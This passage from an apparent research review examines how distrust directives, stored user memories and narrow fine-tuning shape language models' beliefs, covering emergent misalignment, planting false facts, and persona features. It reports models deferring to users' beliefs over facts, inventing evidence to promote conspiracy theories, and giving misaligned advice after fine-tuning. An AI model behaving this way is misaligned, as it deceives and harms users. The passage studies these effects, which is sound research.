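Even without any added beliefs, the models tended to agree that the truth is hidden (average 3.8) and that there are no coincidences (3.4), so the rise to above 4.5 was smaller for these themes than for UFOs. The models were not just agreeing with everything, because their scores barely changed on two control sets. One contained odd, unrelated items, and the other measured open-minded thinking, such as willingness to consider evidence against one's own view.

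Agreement with the statements about open-mindedness even rose slightly, whereas people who believe in conspiracies tend to score lower on them. Corso and colleagues suggest that the models may have linked conspiracy belief with a liking for alternative explanations, and that models may reproduce human psychology imperfectly.

Much of the main result reflects instruction-following, since the models had to predict the answers of a survey participant who held the listed beliefs. Psychologists designed these questionnaires to measure a general outlook that makes people more likely to believe many different conspiracy theories. Someone who accepts a long list of statements about secret governments probably also suspects a cover-up about aliens, so a high score was close to the right answer and does not show that the model adopted that outlook itself.

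The models had to supply beliefs that the prompt left out, which shows that they had learned what beliefs tend to go together. They had also learned which people tend to hold them. In a separate test with demographic profiles, they predicted more conspiratorial answers for older people, poorer people and Republicans. A model needs to have learned such associations before a line about distrust can suggest a whole outlook to it. But the experiment does not show that a model would apply them without being asked to play a role.

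Of the themes that Corso and colleagues put in the prompt, mistrust in science is the closest to a source distrust directive, because scientists are a class of source. Its 23 statements alone might have raised agreement with statements about UFOs or secret groups, but they averaged their results over all the themes, so the effect of this one is unknown.

### Four explanations for spillover

When a model told to distrust the media also starts to doubt drug regulators, at least four explanations are possible, and more than one may apply.

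| Explanation | What the model does | Where answers should change | What should remove the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona inference | Answers like the kind of speaker who would say this | On topics where such speakers often hold unusual views | A neutral reason to avoid the press, such as a licensing dispute |
| Accommodation | Gives the user the answer they seem to want | On topics where the user seems to have an opinion | Attributing the distrust to someone other than the user |
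| Literal instruction-following | Applies the directive to everything it appears to cover | On anything the model associates with the media | A precise statement of what the directive covers |
| Loss of counter-evidence | Gives less weight to articles that would have corrected an error | Only where the press had better information | The same information from a source outside the press |

The persona inference explanation builds on an earlier idea. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that a model groups the speakers in its training text by shared features and uses these groups to infer how a speaker will behave in a new context. If many writers who attack "the media" also doubt vaccines, a prompt that sounds like them could make doubt about vaccines more likely. On this explanation, banning newspapers for licensing reasons should cause much less spillover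 than banning them for dishonesty, even though both bans remove the same sources, because the licensing ban does not sound distrustful.

Losing counter-evidence can change a model's answers without changing its character. In the example of the rumoured mass poisoning, ignoring the newspapers is enough to raise belief in the rumour. This explanation can't account for the results of Corso and colleagues, whose models had no documents to ignore. It could account for Hagar's results, since a model could give the newspapers less weight even though every article was still available. A researcher could check by deleting the newspaper articles and leaving out the distrust memory. If the answers changed in the same way, the missing evidence would be enough to explain the effect.

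Literal instruction-following explains more of Corso and colleagues' result than of Hagar's, because Corso and colleagues used a command and Hagar used a description. Research on harmful examples in prompts also suggests that obedience matters. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* cites an earlier finding that instructing models to prioritise the context made bad behaviour spread more to unrelated questions.

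Persona inference and accommodation are the hardest to separate because a memory about a suspicious user could trigger either. The design of *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) could help. In one part, the user reveals a political identity, an opinion or both. In the other, the system prompt also gives the model a political identity. A similar experiment on media distrust could attribute the same distrustful statement to the user in one condition and to the model's assigned character in another. If the answers changed only when the user was distrustful, accommodation would be the better explanation.

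### Do models tell sceptical users what they want to hear?

Pulipaka and colleagues found that stored memories could lead nearly every model they tested to accommodate the user. Besides tests of leakage between topics, their benchmark contains 200 cases in which the model has a memory of the user's beliefs or identity and is asked a non-leading factual question. The model fails if it defers to the memory instead of answering objectively. The median failure rate among the 18 models was about 97%, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed in 59% of cases. Turning the memories off reduced failures substantially.

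The search for difficult cases inflates these rates, as it did in the tests of leakage. The scoring also inflates them, because it counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad. The results are good evidence that stored beliefs can distort factual answers, but they are not a reliable estimate of how often a memory about the press would do so.

Information about the user can also affect a model's accuracy when it isn't stored in memory. *Who's Asking?* (2025) added descriptions of the person asking to factual questions and found that some credulous and adversarial personas made models less accurate, even though the correct answers were the same for every persona.

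Some models do the opposite of accommodating a sceptic. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) asked three open models of seven or eight billion parameters about climate change, vaccines and evolution. The question stayed the same, but the user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Some questions were about established facts. In others, the user asserted a common myth, which the model should have corrected.

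None of the models moved away from the scientific consensus on climate change. Llama 3.1 asserted the consensus about three times as much with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one. Qwen 2.5 also asserted it more, but in a softer tone, and Mistral hardly changed. A concerned user had almost no effect on any of them, so the user's strong feelings alone do not explain the changes.

A sceptical user made Llama's corrections of vaccine myths slightly weaker, whereas the same kind of user had strengthened its corrections of climate myths. The pattern on climate also changed in longer conversations. After five turns of rising scepticism, ending in openly conspiratorial language, Llama corrected myths more firmly but stated established facts less firmly. The longer test used few questions, so it gives better evidence that the pattern can change than of how much it changes.

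Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from each model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen but at most 72% of the time for Mistral. Mistral's answers may therefore have stayed steady mainly because its internal activity barely reflected the user's scepticism. In the longer conversations, Mistral too began to assert the consensus more strongly.

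These results count against the idea that any hint of distrust makes a model more conspiratorial. The models were small and old, and Cheon relied mostly on counting phrases that assert, hedge or present two sides. Developers may also have trained the models especially hard on climate change, where the consensus is well known. Distrust of the media could have a larger effect on a breaking story, where the model has less knowledge to draw on. Even so, a single model responded differently on climate and vaccines, so a test on one topic cannot establish how that model treats sceptical users in general.

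### What an instruction to be accurate can do

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a line in a prompt could counteract other instructions in the same prompt that push a model towards conspiracy theories. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

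The first three studies used GPT-4o. The first used a version with almost no safeguards, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an added instruction to "always use accurate and truthful arguments".

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Share of false claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
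| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The standard safeguards made little difference, but the accuracy instruction cut the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by about 60% and barely changed its ability to debunk them. To check for false claims, the researchers had another AI system with web access check statements from the conversations.

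Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory when instructed to. This happened about 15% of the time with the accuracy instruction, compared with 3% without it. The model often began to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Participants' belief fell by 14.4 points in the conversations where the model failed to argue for the theory. The accuracy instruction also helped when the model did argue for the theory, because its arguments had only 64% of their usual effect.

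The remaining effect came largely from true statements, which would pass a sentence-by-sentence accuracy check. The model could select suspicious facts, omit their context, or place two true claims together so that they implied a false one. For example, it might truthfully describe a government's past secret experiments to make an unrelated rumour seem likely.

The fourth study used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 complied in only 21% of conversations and lowered belief by 14 points even when told to raise it. A model's tendency towards accuracy can therefore be strong enough to resist a prompt without an extra instruction, but in most of these models it was not.

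These experiments show that a model can produce conspiratorial arguments even when it has the knowledge to avoid most of the false claims in them, though they did not test distrust of any source. GPT-4o's weights were the same in the second and third studies, and one added instruction made its claims much more accurate. This favours explanations in which the prompt changes how a model uses its knowledge, such as obedience or role-play, over those in which the model loses that knowledge.

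An accuracy instruction might work less well alongside a source distrust directive. GPT-4o could judge accuracy by everything it had learned, including from the press. A model that has also been told that the press is unreliable might no longer treat a wire report as accurate information, and could then reject a true report while following both instructions. Nobody appears to have tested the two instructions together.

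More precise wording may help with this conflict. Guo and colleagues had a model judge the same 280 claims under four briefings on misinformation tactics and under none. One briefing consisted only of a reminder to judge a claim's plausibility separately from its style, and to be sceptical only when a claim both used manipulative tactics and was implausible. The same reminder made the full briefing helpful for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A directive about the media could contain a similar condition, so that a report's origin alone would never be enough reason to reject it.

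For stored memories, Pulipaka and colleagues compared several protective prompts on five models. A prompt to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary reduced failures, but the models then used helpful memories less. An automated search for better wording produced the best compromise, a prompt that asked the model to sort memories by relevance and to "never treat the user's subjective beliefs, preferences, or controversial opinions as factual truth". With such a prompt, a model could remember that a user distrusts newspapers and explain its sources more fully, without treating the distrust as evidence about the news.

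Removing memories before they reach the model is a less precise method. When the researchers passed on only memories that closely resembled the question, the rate of undue deference fell from 88% to 14%, but the rate of failure to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Having another model choose the relevant memories barely reduced deference. That kind of filter would probably keep a memory about distrust of the media too, because it would look relevant to almost any question about the news.

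## How training teaches a model which sources to believe

A prompt about "the media" draws on what the model learned about the media in training. A model can learn which sources are reliable during training without being told, from how well each source's text agrees with the rest of the data. It could learn to distrust sources in the same way, but the result depends heavily on whether those sources are wrong more often than others.

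### Why agreement lowers the loss

In training, a model predicts each next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. The loss on each piece is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed, so a lower probability means a higher loss. A probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss, and a probability of 1% adds 4.6.

Suppose the training data uses invented names for four historical figures. Some documents state who each name refers to, and each statement begins with one of two meaningless tags, "zq7" or "mv2". Other documents contain questions and answers about the same names.

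| Statement | Answer to "What did this person do?" |
|---|---|
| zq7: bex is Cleopatra | Queen |
| zq7: lom is Mozart | Composer |
| mv2: dut is Socrates | Painter |
| mv2: fip is Darwin | Singer |

A model that ignores a statement gives each of the ten possible occupations a 10% probability. A model that relies on the statement gives 90% to the implied occupation and splits the rest among the other nine.

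| Statements the model relies on | Total loss on the four answers |
|---|---|
| None | 9.2 |
| All | 9.2 |
| Only those tagged zq7 | 4.8 |
| Only those tagged mv2 | 13.6 |

Training therefore favours relying on zq7 and ignoring mv2, although no document describes either tag as reliable. Reversal, which here means ruling out whatever an mv2 statement implies, would lower the loss only to 4.6, because nine other occupations remain possible. Reversal would help much more with yes-or-no questions. If a source is always wrong, ignoring it gives a loss of 0.69 per question, while believing the opposite with 90% confidence gives a loss of 0.11. Judging by these losses, a model could learn contrarianism most easily from claims that are simply true or false.

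### The experiment with two tags

A model could also reach a low loss by memorising the four answers, without learning anything about the tags. To find out whether it has learned about the tags, researchers have to give it new statements. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, did this with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, on matters such as occupation and nationality, and then proceeded as follows:

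1. **Aliases.** They replaced most of the people's names in the questions with random strings.
2. **First stage.** They fine-tuned the model on questions with answers and on separate definitions, which linked an alias to a person. Every definition began with one of two random tags. The answers always fitted the definitions with the reliable tag and never fitted those with the unreliable tag.
3. **Second stage.** They fine-tuned the same model on definitions of new aliases. Both tags appeared again, but there were no questions.
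4. **Test.** They asked the model about the new aliases. All the new definitions were correct for this test, so more right answers meant that the model had absorbed more of them.

The model answered questions about new aliases more accurately when the aliases had the reliable tag. The researchers describe the gap as "small but significant". It held across 20 runs, each with fresh tags and aliases, and was substantially larger when they asked directly who an alias was. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, because the data contained no questions and the model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning, since ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

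The controls complicate this result. In the first stage, definitions with the unreliable tag made answers slightly worse than having no definition, so the model partly absorbed them even though they contradicted its training answers. In the second stage, the researchers included a tag the model had never seen. When they asked the model directly who an alias was, it did better with this new tag than with the reliable one, which they could not explain. When they combined the two stages into one, it did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. The gap between the reliable and unreliable tags in the direct test may therefore reflect distrust of the unreliable tag more than extra trust in the reliable one.

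The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in Llama 2, in questions about books and films, and in a small image-recognition network. However, it largely depended on the person's name coming last in the definition.

The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were in the first stage. When each tag marked correct definitions half the time, the model ignored the tags and learned definitions according to whether they fit the training answers. When the tags were right for 95% of people, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the reliable tag than on correct definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers supported the correct ones.

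### Why it might happen

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two main explanations, which could both be true. One is gradient alignment. Each training example pushes the weights in a direction called its gradient. After the first stage, the push from a definition with the reliable tag was closer to the push from the right answers about that alias. Learning the definition would then also improve the answers. The researchers measured this alignment but could not establish what causes it. Processing more examples per update weakened the effect, as their theory predicts, but also made the model worse at the whole task.

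The other explanation is selective retrieval, in which the model stores the two kinds of definition differently and learns to draw mainly on the reliable kind. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity while it answered questions. In the standard setup, the classifiers could not identify which tag an alias had carried, so the model probably doesn't use the tag when it answers.

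Alternatively, the tags may have come to mean something like "is" and "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this reading useful but note that it would not have predicted their result. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats the effect as a kind of inference, in which a source's reliability is the hypothesis that best explains the rest of the data.

### Agreement is not the same as accuracy

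In these experiments, a reliable source was one that agreed with the other training documents, which could be wrong. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%, while smaller models showed no preference.

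When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models of all four sizes gave the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8% of the time. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. Models did favor the truth over one other false rule, even though that rule was also consistent. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on conflicting facts gave the two answers average probabilities of 43% and 41%.

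A model could therefore learn to trust a set of websites that repeat the same false story, if enough of its other training text agrees with them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise this danger and give conspiracy theories as an example. A model could learn to distrust the press in the same way if its training data contained many more attacks on news reports than confirmations of them.

### Source labels in pretraining

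In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns from an enormous collection of documents, usually without systematic labels showing where they came from. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested the effect of adding a label. In one synthetic test, mixing in junk text reduced the amount of useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20. With a special marker before every useful document, the reduction was only a factor of 2, because the model learned on its own to prioritise the marked text. However, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues note, "useful" here depended on how often a subject came up, so the test did not measure whether models can recognise accurate sources.

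Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the real address of the source website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

Random strings worked as well as the addresses if each website kept the same string. The model therefore didn't need a site's name or reputation, only a way to tell which documents came from the same site. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or that it may just organise the text better without evaluating any source. Their results don't show which explanation is right.

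The labels did affect the model's answers after training. The model answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the address of a trivia website came before each question, but only 53.6% when the address was that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The model had the same knowledge both times, so the address must have affected how it used that knowledge, which is consistent with persona inference.

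Broad labels seem to help models less than specific ones. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up pretraining but that quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels helped but coarse ones did not. "The media" is a far coarser label than a web address, so it may give a model little to learn from. But both studies measured how quickly models improved, not which sources the models believed.

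### Documents marked as false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that models often fail to apply a warning label while they learn, so developers can't rely on marking unreliable documents and keeping them in the training data. The researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 invented documents about a single false fact, mixed with ordinary web text. One set of documents gave 450°F as the standard temperature for baking cakes, when the usual figure is 350°F. The team repeated this for 24 false facts and varied the documents in several ways.

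| Change to the training material | Effect on the model's belief in the false fact |
|---|---|
| Crediting claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or none | No strong effect |
| Adding a notice that the document is false | Lower only for facts that contradict basic knowledge |
| Adding a notice that lists the false parts | Lower only for facts that contradict basic knowledge |
| Telling the model, in documents, to pretend the fact is true | Lower, but not prevented for every fact |
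| Telling the model, in chats, to pretend the fact is true | Prevented for every type of fact |

When the researchers asked the models whether the marked documents could be trusted, the models easily recognised the documents as false. They either did not use this ability during training or absorbed the content anyway. A similar gap appears when models answer questions. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reliable sources change models' answers barely more than unreliable ones do.

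Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend worked because the model learned the false fact as part of a role. When they removed the instruction before testing, the model went back to its usual answers. A notice that a document is false doesn't give the model a role like this.

These results seem to conflict with the two-tag experiment, where a label did affect what the model absorbed. The results probably differ because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model had seen thousands of answers that contradicted definitions with the unreliable tag, while the documents in Slocum and colleagues' study all supported one another and only the warning indicated a problem. A label may not have much effect until the training data has shown errors in statements that carry it. The label's ordinary meaning can still have a small effect. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first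 stage and used "is" and "is not" as tags, the model absorbed the "is" definitions better on direct questions about names, but not on questions about the people's lives.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, taught a model the opposite lesson, to believe whatever appeared inside a particular tag. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about false facts, each of which began with its fact inside the tag. They also included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They then put new false facts in the tag. The original model treated these as its own knowledge in 9% of answers to simple questions, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The acquired beliefs were weaker when a user challenged them, but the model had clearly learned a general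 rule about the tag.

### What a label on a whole class would teach

A model can learn to trust some sources more than others when their labels track real errors. Suppose its training data contains early casualty figures from two newspapers, along with later official counts that usually confirm one paper and contradict the other. The two-tag experiment suggests that the model would learn less from new articles by the inaccurate paper. This effect has been shown only with random tags and artificial data, and it was small.

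The model would probably learn little from a label applied to a whole class of sources regardless of accuracy, as it did from the tags that were right half the time. For example, if a developer adds "biased" to every newspaper article and changes nothing else, the label doesn't show which articles contain errors. If most of the articles agree with the rest of the data, the model could even learn to treat "biased" as a sign of reliable text, though this is conjecture.

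Training a model on answers that dismiss newspapers is more likely to change the model than instructing it to dismiss them. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 answers that each reject a newspaper report, and 900 of the reports are true. The loss is lowest when the model rejects all 1,000, whether or not they are true. The model could learn to write dismissals while still storing the reported facts as true. It could also learn to distrust newspapers, or to reject any confident report from an established source. Because every example involves a newspaper, the training data does not distinguish between these possibilities. Adding answers that accept accurate reports from courts and regulators would at least penalise the model for rejecting every established source.

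Experiments support parts of this account. A tag can outweigh the accuracy of individual statements, and a model can apply what it learned about a tag to new statements. None of these experiments trained a model to distrust a real class of sources, so it is conjecture that distrust of newspapers would extend to regulators or scientists, or turn into reversal.

How a developer trains the directive into the model may also matter. If the directive is in the prompt throughout training, the model may learn distrust as a role and drop it when the prompt is gone, as Slocum and colleagues' models did with facts they had only pretended to believe. Ye and colleagues' method for moving a prompt into the weights trains the model without the prompt, so it may be more likely to cause a lasting change. Training a model to deny things it still represents as true may also risk emergent misalignment, since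 Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that models gave more misaligned answers the more strongly they disbelieved what they were trained to say.

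## Whether narrow training in distrust would spread

A developer who fine-tunes a model to dismiss newspaper reports intends to teach it one narrow habit, but emergent misalignment is evidence that narrow training can affect a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. That evidence applies to distrust training only as far as such training resembles the cases researchers have tested.

### The insecure-code experiment

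Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security holes, then asked it open questions unrelated to programming. The model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, mention answers that told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity.

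A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish did not count. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide, because the researchers picked the eight questions after seeing which produced interesting behaviour.

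In the control condition, the code was nearly the same but the user asked for it for a security course, and broad misalignment largely disappeared. What the model learns therefore seems to depend more on what the training examples imply about the speaker's intentions than on the code itself. The educational framing does not always reduce misalignment in smaller models. When Nadaf repeated the comparison with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

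Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found that training on code alone also made the model less truthful about unrelated subjects. Misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on their general test and by 19.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

### Wrong facts instead of insecure code

Later experiments trained models on bad medical, financial or sports advice instead of insecure code. This is closer to distrust training, because a model that dismisses accurate reports also gives wrong factual answers. The effects of training on bad advice may also spread more easily. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice, and never after training on insecure code.

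Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers can make it misaligned on unrelated questions even when the wrong answers are harmless. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on incorrect answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mild trivia error placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extreme one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. After training on the mathematics errors, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme.

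After training, the model stated wrong answers, but its probabilities on multiple-choice questions still favoured the right ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment. They tested this by teaching a model single false facts, using examples from either a model instructed to assert the false fact or a model that had read a coherent description of a world in which it was true. The second method made the model believe the falsehood more deeply but produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

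Adding a coherent story about a corrupt press to distrust training might reduce the misalignment, but it would also make the model more likely to believe the story. Reports about events after the model's training may be different, because dismissing them would not contradict anything the model already believes. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test such events.

The form of the training data also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. However, in their study of what shapes emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues trained models on human-written answers from an online chemistry forum and found that both the most upvoted and the most downvoted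 answers caused some broad misalignment, with the downvoted ones causing more. A company that trained a model on press criticism written as essays might therefore see less spread than one that used dismissive chatbot replies.

### A kind of speaker the model already knows

A common explanation is persona inference. Pretraining text includes reckless advisers, swindlers and villains, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write like one of them on any subject. Persona inference might also explain spillover from a prompt.

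OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for personas in a model's internal activity. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates this activity into many features, each tending to respond to one recognisable kind of text. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was especially effective at controlling misalignment. Amplifying features of this kind increased misalignment, and suppressing them reduced it.

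Vetter and colleagues found a similar pattern in four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and personas that users adopt to bypass safeguards. It weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The link to sarcasm suggests that the tone of distrust training could matter, since dismissing a newspaper with a sneer may activate different features from dismissing it politely.

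Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. The test ran the same response through an unmodified model twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. Since only the description changed, it accounted for the difference in the model's internal activity. Four unrelated subjects, including code and medicine, produced overlapping patterns of difference, which Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

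Removing this persona subspace from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the persona subspace to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. These results are strong evidence that the subspace causes broad misalignment in the one 14-billion-parameter model tested. However, removing it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on, so this method cannot keep a narrow habit while preventing its spread.

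If distrust training works in the same way, its effects depend on what kind of speaker the model infers from its training answers. "The paper's own figures don't support its headline" could come from a careful fact-checker, while "of course they would print that" sounds more like a partisan or a conspiracy theorist. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that fine-tuning one model on six different datasets produced distinct misaligned personas. A model trained to distrust newspapers therefore seems more likely to develop a general suspicion of institutions than to start praising dictators.

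### How common the spread is, and whether it is predictable

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code, using two random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became consistently misaligned. Three others became misaligned with only one seed.

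The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the models had learned most of the task. Stopping early avoided any statistically detectable misalignment and kept, on average, 93% of the models' skill. In five of the seven runs that had shown the effect, stopping early could keep at least 90% of the skill. On medical data, it avoided the spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases. Schreiber and Goldstein note that misalignment is harder to separate from the task when the two are close in meaning. That is a concern for distrust training because the intended habit and the feared one are both about what to believe.

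Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relation between how well a model learns a habit and how far it spreads. They trained five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to give unsafe advice or to flatter users excessively on one subject, and then measured the same behaviour on other subjects. The results approximately followed this equation:

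Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function. It converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and about 98% becomes 2. This stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, so that a curved relation between two rates becomes a straight line. The slope β describes how quickly the habit spreads as the model learns it, and α sets the starting level. With invented values, α = −0.5 and a slope of either 0.6 or 0.3, the equation gives these rates:

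| Unsafe answers on the trained subject | On another subject, slope 0.6 | On another subject, slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 14% | 21% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 54% | 42% |
| 98% | 76% | 54% |

For each pair of subjects, models of different sizes and families fell roughly on one line. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted a model's results from the other four, the predictions explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery. There were exceptions, such as one model with a slope of 0.16 when the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

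Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the strength of regularisation mostly moved a model along its line, so these settings reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that misalignment tended to rise as training loss fell, and that different learning schedules did not prevent this. Early stopping can still be useful. If α is very low, the rate on other subjects stays close to zero until the model has learned the habit quite well, which would fit what Schreiber and Goldstein saw with insecure code.

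Restricting training to the model's last three layers changed the slope for unsafe advice. In the example of medical training and do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained. The restriction made almost no difference for flattery, which spread to other subjects nearly as strongly as the model had learned it. Distrust may resemble flattery more than unsafe advice, since both are ways of responding that a model can apply to almost any subject. If so, distrust could spread easily, and training only the later layers would not contain it.

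### When a lesson stays with its prompt

Training examples often include a system prompt, and a model may learn a habit only for conversations that begin the same way. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, investigated when this happens. They trained 120 models on four behaviours, including flattery and mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. They then measured how narrowly each model had learned its behaviour:

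narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Suppose a model mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt. Its narrowness is 10 points if it also mentions them in 80% of answers under other prompts, and 85 points if it mentions them in 5%.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears without a system prompt, and that this persona influences its answers under every other prompt. Before training, they measured how far each training prompt moved the model's internal activity from the default. Larger shifts tended to go with narrower learned behaviour, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. For example, a habit of mentioning goblins spread widely when learned under "You are a helpful assistant", but stayed with the training prompt when learned under some more unusual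 ones.

They also changed the distance directly. When they first trained the model to answer under a playful prompt as it would by default, what it later learned under that prompt spread more. This makes it more likely that distance from the default helps cause narrowness. By this reasoning, dismissals of newspapers would spread most if a developer trained them with no system prompt or a generic one. A prompt such as "You are a bitter former press officer" should confine them better, but the behaviour would then appear mainly when that prompt was present.

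### Doubts about the persona explanation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is ordinary generalization from similar examples. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each test question was from its average activity on the training questions. After fine-tuning, the model generally gave its most malicious answers to the closest questions. The correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models prompted to act as an evil persona showed no such pattern.

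Changing only the format of the training data, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, lowered misalignment by about half on average. After medical training, the internal direction that separated misaligned from aligned answers had almost nothing in common with the one found after insecure-code training. Suppressing the insecure-code direction in the medical model made it more misaligned.

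This conflicts with Nadaf's finding that code and medicine share a persona subspace. The studies used different models, and Nadaf examined a model before fine-tuning while Li and colleagues compared models afterwards, so both results could be right. The training data could strengthen an existing structure and still leave each fine-tuned model with its own pattern. For now, similarity to the training questions is probably the safer basis for predictions, because it doesn't require assuming what character the model has adopted.

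*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes training one copy of a model to prefer coastal American teams and another to prefer southern ones. Both copies' political answers changed in similar ways, occasionally becoming radical. The first did not become liberal or the second conservative, as one might plausibly have guessed from the personas associated with those preferences. A person's guess about which beliefs go together may therefore be a poor guide to what a model learns.

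Measurement is another weakness of this research. Domingues and colleagues replaced the usual single misalignment rate with separate scores for eight behaviours, including hallucination, flattery and deception. They tested eight models on 13 training datasets, left out questions on the subject of the training, and also tested copies trained on harmless answers to the same prompts. Models with the same overall misalignment rate often had very different scores on the eight behaviours. The eight don't include conspiratorial reasoning or distrust of accurate sources, so a model could become much more suspicious without this benchmark detecting it directly.

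### How closely distrust training fits

| Feature | Insecure code or wrong advice | Training to dismiss newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| One pattern repeated across the examples | Yes | Yes |
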